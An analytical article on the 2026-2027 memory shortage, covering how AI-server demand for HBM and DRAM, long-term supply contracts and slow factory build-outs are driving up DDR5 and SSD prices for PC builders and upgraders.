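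A few days later, *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that Nvidia had tested at least three versions of Rubin Ultra, some with 192 GB and 256 GB. Those capacities are consistent with stacks of eight dies, which hold two-thirds as much as stacks of twelve of the same dies. TrendForce had expected Rubin Ultra to have 384 GB with twelve-die HBM4E, and 256 GB is two-thirds of that. Similarly, 192 GB is two-thirds of the 288 GB in today's Rubin.

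The cut in the samples' memory is better judged against 384 GB than against the 1 TB that Nvidia originally announced. 권 uses the 1 TB figure, which makes the cut look much larger. The 1 TB version, which Nvidia showed in March, combined four processor chips in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*. By June, Wccftech was describing what looked like a smaller package with two processor chips and eight HBM stacks. A package half the size would have carried much less memory even without a shortage.

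Nvidia seems to have chosen the shorter stacks. On 8 September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a move from twelve dies per stack to eight. The research firm SemiAnalysis also treated the change as made, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达Rubin Ultra缩水*. Neither account is based on an announcement by Nvidia, and at the end of September TrendForce still described eight-die stacks only as the option that chip companies would consider first. It is also unclear whether Nvidia will use HBM4E, which would give each processor 256 GB, or HBM4, which would give it 192 GB.

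SemiAnalysis explains the change differently, arguing that running AI models depends more on how fast memory delivers data than on how much it holds, so Nvidia gets better value from shorter stacks. Both explanations can be true, because the shortage TrendForce describes made the extra capacity so expensive.

An eight-die HBM stack uses a third fewer DRAM dies than a twelve-die stack, but it still needs a base die. TrendForce therefore expects its price per gigabyte to be 10% to 20% higher, 박 (2026) reported in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*. At that price, the whole stack would cost only 20% to 27% less.

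The change is unlikely to release many wafers for PC memory. The dies that Nvidia saves on twelve-die stacks would be enough to equip 50% more processors, and TrendForce expects demand for HBM to exceed supply throughout 2027. If Nvidia builds more processors, the servers that house them will also need more ordinary DRAM.

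## Why do PCs get less of the memory that is left?

AI servers need ordinary DRAM as well as HBM. Cloud providers can pay more for this DRAM than PC brands, and they can reserve it years ahead. In August 2026, TrendForce estimated that HBM and registered server modules (RDIMMs) would together take 51% of the year's DRAM bits, according to DRAMeXchange's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026). HBM accounts for about 9%, which leaves about 42% for the server modules. Phones, PCs, graphics cards, cars and everything else share the other 49%.

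Servers take a larger share of factory capacity than of bits because HBM needs more wafers per bit. In July, C.K. Chang, chief executive of the Taiwanese module maker Apacer, put servers' share of capacity at about 60%, according to Tom's Hardware's *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%*. TrendForce's figures give about 58% for HBM and RDIMMs together, if HBM uses 22% of wafers and RDIMMs use as many wafers per bit as other ordinary DRAM.

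### How makers divide their output

Memory makers decide what to produce, and for whom, based on what each product earns, what they have already promised, and which customers they most want to keep.

Customers then receive quotas. Early in 2026, TrendForce's news site relayed a report that most phone and PC brands could secure only 50% to 70% of the memory they had planned to buy that year. For 2027, many customers would get 60% to 70% of what they had asked for, according to a DigiTimes report summarized in Notebookcheck's *AI demand could leave PC makers fighting over shrinking DRAM supply*.

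These percentages compare deliveries with requests, not with the previous year's deliveries. Buyers who expect a quota tend to request more than they need. For example, a PC brand that needs 100 units, requests 150 and gets 65% of its request receives about 98.

In its summer forecasts, TrendForce expected the combined supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow 27% in 2027, and total bit supply to grow 24%. The supply for everything else would then grow by about 21%, so these forecasts don't imply that PC memory will shrink. PC supply can fall only if other products take more than this entire increase, or if makers favor servers more than TrendForce expected in August.

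There is some evidence for both. At the end of September, TrendForce blamed severe PC shortages on makers shifting capacity to servers. The 51% also doesn't include the LPDDR in AI servers, so those servers use part of the other 49% too.

### Server modules for AI agents

An AI model does most of its computing on processors with HBM. An agent also runs programs, searches files and operates a browser, and ordinary server processors (CPUs) do this work with their own DRAM. A data center that runs thousands of agents at once needs separate working memory for each.

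In May, TrendForce expected cloud providers to buy more server DRAM and pay higher prices for it because the number of CPUs in AI systems was growing. It cited Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which has one CPU for every two AI processors.

Server memory modules called RDIMMs compete most directly with PC memory because they can use the same DDR5 chips. A typical 64 GB RDIMM carries about 80 GB of chips, including those for error correction. That is enough for five notebooks with 16 GB each.

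Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reproduced TrendForce's August table of quarter-over-quarter changes in the contract prices that cloud providers pay.

| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 (estimate) | Q4 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server DDR5 | +93% to 98% | +53% to 58% | +13% to 18% | +3% to 8% |
| LPDDR5X | +58% to 85% | +80% to 85% | +8% to 13% | 0% to +5% |
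| HBM4 | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

By the end of 2026, server DDR5 would cost 3.4 to 4 times as much as it did at the end of 2025, and LPDDR5X 3.1 to 4.1 times as much. The actual increases may be larger, because TrendForce raised its fourth-quarter forecast in September. The price of HBM4, which is sold on annual contracts, stayed the same.

### LPDDR in AI servers

The CPUs in Nvidia's newest racks use LPDDR5X, mounted on removable SOCAMM modules, instead of RDIMMs. This saves electricity, but it means data centers now compete with phone and notebook makers, which once bought most of this memory.

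Nvidia's specification allows up to 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X for each CPU, so a rack with 36 CPUs can hold 54 TB, as much as about 3,400 notebooks with 16 GB each. At more than 1,000 racks a month, filling every rack to the maximum would take as much memory as at least 3.4 million notebooks a month. The wafers used for the same racks' HBM could make memory for 3.7 million notebooks a month. The racks' actual LPDDR5X use is probably below the maximum, since customers can order less and LPDDR has become expensive.

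Still, DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA LPDDR需求大增 2027年採購量恐超越蘋果與三星* (2026) reported a market forecast that Nvidia would overtake the phone makers Apple and Samsung in 2027 as the world's largest buyer of LPDDR. The forecast counts memory for Nvidia's AI PCs as well as its servers.

### Workstation cards and AI desktops

AI workstation cards carry three times as much GDDR as consumer cards, according to 快科技. This is correct for Nvidia's top models, since the RTX Pro 6000 has 96 GB and the GeForce RTX 5090 has 32 GB. Most gaming cards have much less than 32 GB, so the gap is usually wider.

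GDDR was already scarce. According to I-Connect007's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*, TrendForce expected GDDR prices to rise in the second quarter of 2026 because makers were giving it little capacity, even though costly memory was weakening demand for notebooks and gaming devices. Workstation cards affect main memory only indirectly. They take GDDR chips that could have gone into gaming cards, and they reduce the supply of DDR5 only if makers use more wafers for GDDR.

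快科技's comparison of one AI desktop with eight notebooks holds for the original DGX Spark, which has 128 GB of LPDDR5X. But *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (Funk, 2026) reports that Nvidia introduced a 64 GB version on 2 October, three weeks before 快科技's article appeared. By the same comparison, that version uses as much memory as four notebooks.

The 64 GB DGX Spark starts at $4,999, according to Kampman (2026) in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*, whereas the 128 GB model cost $3,999 at its launch in 2025. AI desktops add to the demand for LPDDR, but their makers face the same shortage as notebook makers and have started to economize in the same way.

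### What cloud providers can pay

TrendForce estimates that DRAM and flash will take 47% of the large cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expects their total capital spending to rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027.

The 68% looks too high. For every $100 these companies spend on buildings and equipment in 2026, $47 goes to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 going to memory and $48 to everything else. Spending on buildings, power equipment, networks and the non-memory parts of their AI processors would therefore fall about 9% in the middle of a building boom. By mid-October, TrendForce said only that the share would be more than 60%. At exactly 60%, spending on everything else would grow 13%, which is more plausible.

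Even at 60%, cloud providers would spend almost twice as much on memory in 2027 as in 2026. They have already responded to steep price increases by raising their budgets. Server DRAM contract prices rose 64% in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce expected them to rise about another 270% in 2026, a sixfold increase over the 18 months.

Cloud providers can usually pay more than PC brands for the same memory chips. A cloud provider can recover the cost of a server's memory over several years of renting the server out, while a notebook maker has to recover it when it sells the notebook, and many buyers will keep their old notebook if the price rises.

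That advantage has limits. TrendForce expects some providers to save money by putting less memory in each server, and some Chinese providers have since cut their orders, which could leave more chips for PC brands.

### Long-term agreements

The largest buyers also commit earlier. Micron calls its long-term contracts strategic customer agreements. They usually run for five years, from 2026 to the end of 2030, according to Platform Aeronaut's *MU 3Q26 transcript*, a record of Micron's June earnings call. The contracts are take-or-pay, so the customer has to pay for the agreed quantity even if it no longer wants it.

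鲍 reported in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%* that Micron had signed 26 of these agreements by the end of September and that customers had committed to buy more than 75% of its 2027 output. Customers had backed the agreements with $32 billion in financial commitments, mostly cash deposits, or more than $1.2 billion per agreement on average. Apacer's stock of memory was worth $383 million at the end of June, so a company of its size can hardly compete for such terms.

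Samsung had signed five-year agreements with five large data center customers by July and was close to signing five more, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028*. By 29 October it had ten large customers under contract and was negotiating with another ten. The customers now include phone, car and network equipment companies as well as data center operators, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*.

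The South Korean brokerage KB Securities estimates that 80% of the memory Samsung plans to make in 2027, including flash, is already booked. *Samsung's 2027 memory output already 80% booked* (Moon, 2026) reported the estimate on 20 October. PC Gamer published *80% of Samsung's data center memory is already sold for 2027* (Kinghorn, 2026) the next day, the same day as TrendForce's PC forecast, but the figure covers all of Samsung's memory, not just data center memory.

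KB's 80% figure combines all of Samsung's HBM with 70% of its conventional DRAM and flash. The 70% is more relevant to PC buyers, since it leaves 30% of conventional memory uncommitted rather than 20%. The weighted average of 100% and 70% is 80% only if HBM makes up about a third of the total. HBM's share is much smaller in gigabytes, so KB is probably measuring output by value.

Some of the committed memory is still available to PCs. PC brands can sign long-term agreements too, and Micron's customers include companies in its consumer segment. But KB's head of research, Kim Dong-won, said that the largest cloud providers were also competing for the memory Samsung hadn't yet committed. Smaller buyers therefore have to compete with those providers for what is left.

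The agreements may also delay relief for PCs. If AI demand weakened, a cloud provider under a take-or-pay contract would still have to pay for its memory, and the maker would have little reason to offer those chips to anyone else until the two sides renegotiated. The price caps in some agreements can also hurt small buyers, because companies without a contract then bear most of any further rise in the market price. But a maker can charge those companies more, so it has some reason to keep supplying them.

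### What reaches the module makers

People who build or upgrade PCs depend on module makers, even more so since Micron decided in December 2025 to stop selling its Crucial modules to consumers. At an investor conference on 24 July 2026, Chang said that in 2027 the large memory makers might supply module makers with only 30% of the volume they supplied in 2026. He considered failing to get chips a greater risk for Apacer than paying too much for them.

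The 70% cut applies to what the large makers ship to module makers like Apacer, which also make solid-state drives and memory for industrial machines, and not to the chips and modules that Lenovo, HP and Dell buy directly. Suppose a quarter of all PC memory passed through module makers and the brands' direct purchases stayed the same. A 70% cut to that quarter would reduce the total by 17.5%. Someone upgrading a PC could then find very little memory to buy while new notebooks remained widely available.

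Chang's forecast is probably near the pessimistic end. At the same conference, he expected DRAM contract prices to rise about 30% in the third quarter, but TrendForce later estimated a rise of 13% to 18% for conventional DRAM. If the 30% to 50% cut that Han's sources expected in October applies to buyers without long-term agreements, they would still receive 50% to 70% of their earlier volume.

Gerry Chen, general manager of Team Group, another Taiwanese module maker, gave a similar account in September but no figure. He said module makers had recently received notices about their supply (Han, 2026, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*). Han linked the worsening shortage to the spread of long-term agreements.

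Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point* reported that Chen said on 2 November that Team Group couldn't get enough memory through its contracts and was buying the rest on the spot market. He said spot prices were 30% to 50% above contract prices. That is plausible, because the basic DDR4 chip's spot price in late November was about 55% above its October contract price. A module maker that bought half its chips under contract and half on the spot market at a 40% premium would pay 20% more on average than a PC brand that bought only under contract.

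The spot market is too small to replace lost contract supply for every module maker, and many of the chips traders sell there come from the same chipmakers that are cutting shipments. If many module makers buy there at the same time, they mostly bid up the price of the same chips.

Both companies have a financial interest in the market expecting scarcity, because they hold memory chips that they can sell for more when prices rise. A 10% price increase would add about $38 million to the market value of the memory Apacer held in June. Apacer was also arranging a five-year loan of up to $124 million, partly to buy more chips, and a forecast of severe shortages helps justify the loan to lenders and shareholders.

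The loan is also a reason to take Chang seriously, because Apacer would lose heavily if prices collapsed. The size of its inventory is weaker evidence. The inventory's value rose 48% in the second quarter, but contract prices for server DRAM rose by more than half in the same period, so much of the increase probably reflects more expensive chips rather than a larger reserve for 2027.

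## How much can new factories add in 2027?

Factories that open in 2027 will add very little memory that year. Most of the growth will come from existing buildings, where makers are installing more machines or moving to denser processes. SK hynix expects available supply to allow DRAM demand to grow by around 25% in 2027, about as fast as in 2026 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). That is close to TrendForce's forecast of 24%.

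### From building site to finished chip

A memory maker first builds the factory's shell and the plants that supply its power, water and gases. It then fits out a clean room, where the air is heavily filtered because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Next, engineers have to install, connect and adjust the machines before they can run test wafers.

Large customers test samples from a new production line before they accept its output. This step, called qualification, can take months for server memory and HBM. The yield (the share of chips that work) usually starts low and improves as engineers find the causes of faults, so output keeps rising after all the machines are running.

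SK hynix's M15X factory in Cheongju took a little over three years to complete these steps. The company started moving in equipment in October 2025 after two years of construction, according to Asia Business Daily's *HBM Supply Shortage to Continue Through 2027*. SK hynix planned to begin HBM production there in 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of the year, according to DIGITIMES's *SK hynix Announces 3Q26 Financial Results* (2026). M15X had some advantages because it extends an existing factory and SK hynix opened its clean room early. It still cost more than 20 trillion won, according to TrendForce's news site.

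SK hynix's next factory is on a new site in Yongin, south of Seoul. The company will open the first clean room there in February 2027 and produce the first wafers for sale in the fourth quarter, according to *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (이, 2026). Installing and adjusting the machines will take up the eight to ten months in between. The wafers then have to be cut, packaged and tested, so few of the chips are likely to reach customers before 2028.

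These dates look fairly reliable. Construction of the first phase was about 86% complete in early November, and the February date hasn't changed since *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027* (Han, 2026) reported it in June.

### More memory from existing buildings

A maker can save about two years by using a building it already has. Samsung has shut down an old flash memory line at Hwaseong, removed the equipment and started expanding DRAM production there. Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines* that this should raise general-purpose DRAM capacity by about 15% by the end of 2026. It isn't clear whether the 15% applies to Hwaseong or to all of Samsung, which would be a much larger increase. The project matters to PC buyers because it adds general-purpose DRAM rather than HBM.

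Moving to a denser process doesn't need a new building either, but SK hynix says that shrinking the cells adds fewer bits than it used to, and that each new process needs more steps and equipment than the last.

Memory makers expect to add a lot of output just before 2027 begins. SK hynix forecast that its DRAM shipments would rise about 25% in the fourth quarter of 2026, after a rise of about 10% in the third. If its shipments were equal in the first two quarters of 2026, keeping up the fourth-quarter rate throughout 2027 would raise its annual shipments by about 23%. Samsung forecast a fourth-quarter rise of 15% to 20%, according to a transcript of its October earnings call. Some of these shipments may come from stock, but much of the growth forecast for 2027 doesn't depend on factories that haven't opened yet.

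### The main projects

The table lists the main DRAM projects of the three largest makers.

| Maker | Project | Date | Extra DRAM in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | M15X, Cheongju | Full capacity by end of 2026 | A full year, mainly HBM4 |
| SK hynix | Yongin, first phase | First production wafers in Q4 2027 | Very little |
| SK hynix | Yongin, second phase | Building finished in June 2028 | None |
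| Samsung | Hwaseong, converted flash line | Expansion by end of 2026 | A full year, ordinary DRAM |
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek, fourth factory | Opening in 2026 or 2027 | Some |
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek, fifth factory | Production in 2028 | None |
| Samsung | Yongin, first factory | Opening in 2029 | None |
| Micron | Boise, Idaho, first new factory | First wafers in mid-2027 | Little |
| Micron | Tongluo, Taiwan | Output from second half of 2027 | Little |
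| Micron | Hiroshima, new factory | Equipment from second half of 2028 | None |

Some of these dates are firmer than others. The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (2026) attributes the 2029 date to industry sources, who said it was one to two years earlier than planned. The date for Samsung's fourth Pyeongtaek factory comes from April press coverage, including Chee (2026). The Hiroshima date is recent, from EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028*, published on 28 November. Samsung's date for its fifth Pyeongtaek factory and Micron's dates for Boise and Tongluo are about a year old and may have changed.

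SK hynix is also planning a factory called M17, but Edaily (2026) reported that it will make flash, so it won't add any DRAM.

M15X, one of the two projects that should contribute for the whole of 2027, is mainly for HBM. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*, reports that Samsung has already sold all the HBM it will make in 2027, and that it plans to start mass production of HBM4E in the first half of that year and expand it in the second. Hwaseong is the clearest source of additional ordinary DRAM, although Samsung can also sell that DRAM to server customers.

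### Why the dates range from 2027 to 2029

At the end of July, DRAMeXchange published TrendForce's view that new production lines would start adding meaningful output in the second half of 2027 but wouldn't contribute substantially until 2028. 快科技's account of the October report gives 2029 instead.

Both can be right if they describe different factories. The first group includes the first phase of SK hynix's Yongin site and Micron's Boise factory, which start producing in 2027 and should add substantially to supply in 2028. The second group includes Yongin's second phase, whose building SK hynix expects to finish in June 2028. If installing the machines takes as long as in the first phase, production there would start between February and April 2029, and Micron's Hiroshima factory would also start in 2029, the same year as Samsung's first factory in Yongin.

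On 29 October, Samsung said that extra investment by the industry in 2027 would hardly increase bit output even in 2028, because building a factory and producing wafers in it takes so long (권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*). Samsung added that HBM4E and HBM5 would have larger dies and more layers of metal wiring than earlier generations. Some of the new capacity will therefore be needed just to make the same amount of HBM.

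For PC buyers, 2029 may be the more useful date, because the largest customers have already reserved much of what the first group of factories will make. SK hynix has promised more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to 14 customers under long-term agreements. It considers its DRAM and HBM effectively sold out through 2029, including deals it is still negotiating.

### The estimate that makers will meet 60% of demand

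A widely repeated estimate suggests a much larger shortage. It comes from an April 2026 Nikkei Asia article, which said the leading makers were raising DRAM production "at a pace that will meet only about 60% of demand." News sites interpreted this in different ways. Chee wrote that makers would meet about 60% of demand by the end of 2027, while Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, applied the figure only to memory for AI.

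Two other numbers from the Nikkei article suggest a third meaning. Mujtaba reports in *Memory Makers Will Only Meet 60% of DRAM Demand Through 2027* that production would have to grow 12% a year in 2026 and 2027 to meet demand, but that Counterpoint expected it to grow only 7.5%. That is 62.5% of the growth needed, so the 60% probably means that makers are planning about 60% of the *increase* that buyers need.

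This makes the shortage much smaller. If supply and demand started equal, after two years supply would have grown by about 16% and demand by 25%, so makers would be meeting about 92% of demand.

TrendForce's figures also rule out the literal reading. In July it estimated that DRAM supply in 2026 was only 1% to 2% below demand. For supply to grow 24% in 2027 and still cover only 60% of demand, demand would have to double that year. TrendForce expected the gap to widen in 2027, but by far less.

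Even so, some makers describe shortages that sound closer to the literal 60%. Kota Nosaka, president of Micron Memory Japan, said in November that customers were getting about 50% of the DRAM they requested. Asked about HBM in October, SK hynix said customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. Like the quotas for PC brands, these figures compare deliveries with requests, which can exceed what buyers need. TrendForce's estimate may also leave out buyers who gave up because of the price, such as someone who keeps an old laptop for another year.

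Counterpoint's 7.5% may matter more to PC buyers than the 60%. It probably refers to wafers, because it is far below TrendForce's 24% growth in bits. Suppose the three largest makers start 100 wafers at the end of 2026 and 107.5 a year later. If HBM's share rises from 22% to 30%, as TrendForce forecasts, HBM would take about 10 more wafers, more than the whole increase, and leave about 75 for other DRAM, down from 78.

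TrendForce's forecasts imply that the supply of other DRAM will still grow 19%. For that to happen, each wafer would have to produce over 20% more memory, which is a lot for one year. Makers are probably adding wafers faster than Counterpoint expected in April, for example at Hwaseong, or TrendForce's forecast is too high.

### Why makers aren't expanding faster

IDC argues that memory makers are deliberately limiting output to protect prices because they remember earlier gluts. In June, it described supply as "more controlled than constrained." Makers have reason to be careful, since in 2023, after the previous boom ended, SK hynix made an operating loss of about 7.7 trillion won and Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion.

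SK hynix says it will limit its expansion if demand falls short of expectations. It is building the shells of its new factories early but will open their clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "수요 예상 못 미치면 투자·생산계획 탄력 조정*. Before investing, it also checks whether customers have the money to carry out their plans. It had already said in October 2024 that it would adjust the start of production at new factories to the growth in demand, according to Asia Business Daily's *Increased Infrastructure Investment Next Year*.

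But deliberate restraint doesn't explain much of the shortage in 2027. If makers were holding back production they could easily start, they would have little reason to open clean rooms early or run M15X at full capacity. They are also spending far more. Samsung planned to invest 84.4 trillion won in 2026, about 60% more than in 2025, although this includes its factories for other chips and displays. Micron will reportedly invest about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second, with most of the increase going to buildings. Those buildings can't produce memory in 2027. TrendForce also cites long waits for equipment, so even a finished clean room may stand partly empty for a while.

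The two explanations are compatible because makers' earlier caution led to the physical limit on production in 2027. A factory that will produce a lot of memory that year had to be under construction by about 2024, when makers had just come through heavy losses and were reluctant to build. For 2028 and 2029, makers can still choose how quickly to install machines in their new buildings, so restraint could matter more.

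Long-term agreements give memory makers less reason to hold back on building factories, because building is less risky when customers have promised to pay for the output. Some risk remains, since customers in financial trouble may try to renegotiate.

### Can Chinese makers fill the gap?

CXMT, the largest Chinese DRAM maker, has a better chance than most of supplying more PC memory. It already makes DDR5 and LPDDR5X, and current prices make even an older, less efficient process profitable. Mujtaba wrote in April that CXMT and another Chinese company, YMTC, would double their total output with three new factories, one already running and two due to open later in 2026. But Mujtaba didn't specify which factories belong to CXMT, and YMTC mainly makes flash, so DRAM output may grow much less than total output.

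CXMT's main weakness is its limited access to equipment. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of American chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced DRAM. CXMT also can't buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that its larger rivals use to print the finest patterns on their newest chips. It can still make DDR5 with older machines, but gets fewer bits from each wafer. IDC expects the restrictions to keep limiting Chinese makers' access to newer processes.

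PC brands have shown interest in using CXMT's chips outside China. In February 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that HP and Dell were testing them, and that HP was considering them for computers sold outside the United States. Selling computers with CXMT chips in the United States is harder. From December 2027, US law will largely bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain the chips, and a brand may not want to keep separate versions of a business laptop for government customers.

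CXMT can help foreign buyers even without exporting chips. If Lenovo used more CXMT memory in notebooks sold in China, it could put the Samsung or Micron memory it saved into notebooks sold elsewhere. However, Chinese phone makers and cloud providers also need memory, and CXMT has little reason to charge PC makers much less than those buyers would pay. CXMT is more likely to make PC memory somewhat easier to find in 2027, especially in China, than to make it cheap.

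## What does the shortage cost people who build or upgrade PCs?

In early December 2026, the cheapest 32 GB kits of DDR5-6000, a common speed for gaming PCs, cost $430 to $440 before tax in the United States. That is more than four times what a cheap kit cost in autumn 2025. German shops charged about €490 (Jakobi, 2026, *RAM-Preise*), which includes 19% sales tax. Without the tax, prices in the two countries were almost the same.

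Jakobi's pre-shortage price of $72, which would make the increase sixfold, is the lowest Tom's Hardware has ever recorded for such a kit, and most people paid more.

### Why published prices differ

Tom's Hardware's *RAM price tracking 2026* (2026) lists the lowest price at major US retailers for each size and speed, whatever the brand. It listed ordinary 32 GB DDR5 kits at about $100 to $200 in October 2025 and at $350 or more by January 2026.

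In August 2026 the cheapest DDR5-6000 kit cost $392, while the average on PCPartPicker, a site for planning PC builds, was $572, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months*. The average is higher because it includes premium kits and overpriced listings. A shopper who would accept any brand could pay about 30% less than the average.

MemRadar (2026) tracks 235 memory and storage products at Amazon and Newegg, and uses medians so that one extreme listing can't distort the result. Its median price for DDR5 was $18.74 per gigabyte on 5 December, according to MemRadar's *CORSAIR Vengeance RGB DDR5 32GB 6000MHz CL38 Price History*, up from $17.81 two months earlier, according to MemRadar's *G.Skill Trident Z5 RGB 32GB [2 x 16GB] DDR5*.

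The table combines these figures with a November price from BottleneckPC's *Best RAM Deals November 2026* (2026), a buying guide that earns commission on sales. The October and December prices are approximate because they are medians for DDR5 kits of all sizes, multiplied by 32.

| Date | Cheapest 32 GB DDR5 kit | Average or median |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | – | $108 |
| January 2026 | $350 | – |
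| August 2026 | $392 | $572 |
| 5 October 2026 | – | $570 |
| 19 November 2026 | $488 | – |
| Early December 2026 | $430–440 | $600 |

*RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) gives a higher figure of about $675 as the US average at the end of November. That is possible. In August the PCPartPicker average was 46% above the cheapest price, and if the gap were the same, the average would be about $710 on 19 November and $635 in early December. But buyers can get 32 GB of ordinary memory for less than $675.

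Prices also vary a lot between shops and from day to day. On 5 October, MemRadar listed the same G.Skill kit at $549.99 on Amazon and $659.99 on Newegg. A Corsair kit reached $749 in the first days of December and cost $569.95 on the 5th.

### How much prices rose in a year

*Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026), from the hardware review site GamersNexus, reports that the average price of 32 GB DDR5 kits rose 363% between September 2025 and September 2026, to about 4.6 times the old price. MemRadar's median for DDR5 rose 361% over almost the same period, so the 363% figure looks reliable.

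GamersNexus found that the price of 32 GB DDR4 kits rose 294%, while MemRadar found a 119% rise across DDR4 kits of all sizes, counting only products it was already tracking a year earlier. The higher figure is more plausible for 32 GB kits. They commonly cost $60 to $90 in October 2025, so a 294% rise would take them to between $236 and $355, and Jakobi found the cheapest at about €280 in December.

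GamersNexus reports that the price of 64 GB of DDR5-6000 rose from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400. It gives the increase as around 483%, which is correct for $1,400, but the increase to $1,300 is 442%. These prices are also averages, and BottleneckPC found a 64 GB kit for $999.99 in November.

Most of the increase came before 2026. The Corsair kit already cost $405 in December 2025 and stayed between about $400 and $490 until the end of September. Its average price then jumped 23% in October, to $580. Over the year to 5 December it rose 41%, much less than the tripling in the title of Wood (2026), *Why RAM and SSD Prices Tripled in 2026 (and What to Do)*. Shops had raised their prices before contract prices rose most steeply, in the first quarter of 2026.

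### A gaming PC in 2025 and now

Memory used to be one of the cheaper parts of a gaming PC. The example below is for a mid-range machine with 32 GB of memory and a 1 TB solid-state drive. The other parts have round-figure prices that are the same in both columns, so any difference in the total comes from memory and storage.

| Part | Autumn 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 GB DDR5-6000 kit | $100 | $435 |
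| 1 TB solid-state drive | $65 | $150 |
| Graphics card | $400 | $400 |
| Processor | $200 | $200 |
| Motherboard | $140 | $140 |
| Case, power supply and cooler | $160 | $160 |
| **Total** | **$1,065** | **$1,485** |
| **Memory's share** | **9%** | **29%** |

The drive prices are based on a 1 TB Samsung model that cost about $64 in Germany in August 2025 and $144 in early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *New report shows RAM prices are continuing to fall in Germany* (2026). MemRadar's median price for such drives hardly changed between March and September.

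The PC costs $420 (39%) more than it did, and memory accounts for $335 of the increase. With a kit at the median price of $600, the PC would cost $1,650, and memory would make up 36% of the total. If the graphics card had also gone up by $100, the cheaper build would cost $1,585, and memory would make up 27%. In *One year into the AI-induced RAM apocalypse*, Warwick (2026) also found in July that complete builds had gone up less than memory.

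### Doubling the memory in an existing PC

Higher memory prices raise the cost of a memory upgrade by a larger percentage than the cost of a whole PC, because memory is the only part being bought. Suppose the owner of the 2025 machine wants 64 GB instead of 32 GB. At BottleneckPC's prices of 19 November, a second 32 GB kit cost $488 and a new 64 GB kit cost $1,000, almost as much as the entire PC had cost a year earlier. Until late 2025, 64 GB kits cost just over $200, according to TechRadar's *Good news RAM prices seem to have finally stabilized*.

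Adding a second kit is cheaper, but it requires two free slots, and many small motherboards have only two slots. Four DDR5 modules also usually have to run at a lower speed than two, and kits bought a year apart may contain different chips that don't work well together. An owner who replaces the old kit can sell it, but even if it sold for $300, the upgrade would still cost $700.

Upgrading from 16 GB to 32 GB is more common. Another 16 GB of DDR5 cost $248 on the same day. For an older PC, 16 GB of DDR4 cost $130.

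### Large kits, drives and graphics cards

The largest kits now cost much more per gigabyte than smaller ones. At the August prices, the cheapest 32 GB kit cost about $12 per gigabyte, a 96 GB kit $19 and a 128 GB kit $27, or $3,399 in total. Large modules need denser chips, which server makers probably want too. Tom's Hardware found in January that high-capacity kits were the hardest to get.

Some memory kits have disappeared from normal sale. GamersNexus paid $1,060 in 2024 for 128 GB of registered DDR5 for a video editing machine. By September 2026 that kit was no longer available, and a third-party seller wanted $6,800 for a similar one. A 512 GB set that once cost $4,200 was listed at almost $24,000. Buyers of registered memory compete directly with data centers. The $6,800 and $24,000 figures are asking prices, and it isn't clear that anyone paid them.

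Resellers also affect ordinary kits. In January, Tom's Hardware described shopping bots buying up the few reasonably priced kits within seconds. Bot owners profit only if the next buyer will pay more, so the bots make bargains rarer but don't necessarily raise the general price.

Solid-state drive prices have risen less than DDR5 prices, but they have still more than doubled. GamersNexus found average rises of 137% for 2 TB NVMe drives, which plug straight into the motherboard, and 183% for 2 TB SATA drives, an older type that connects by cable. MemRadar's medians, which cover drives of all sizes, rose 131% for NVMe and 144% for SATA. GamersNexus also reports that a 4 TB Samsung drive went from $390 in 2024 to $1,100, which is a 182% increase, not the 254% it states.

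NVMe prices rose almost 14% in the three months to late September, after falling in the spring. In August, TechRadar's *'The bigger picture now points to a worrying price trend'* reported a prediction that high drive prices would last until 2030. A forecast that far ahead deserves little confidence, but builders who need both memory and storage can't count on a cheaper drive to offset the cost of memory.

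The effect on graphics cards is harder to summarize because their prices also depend on the processor chip, competition between Nvidia and AMD, and the age of the model. GamersNexus lists them among the products whose prices have risen because of costlier memory. The cost of GDDR, the memory graphics cards use, matters most for cheap cards with a lot of it, because it makes up a larger share of their total cost.

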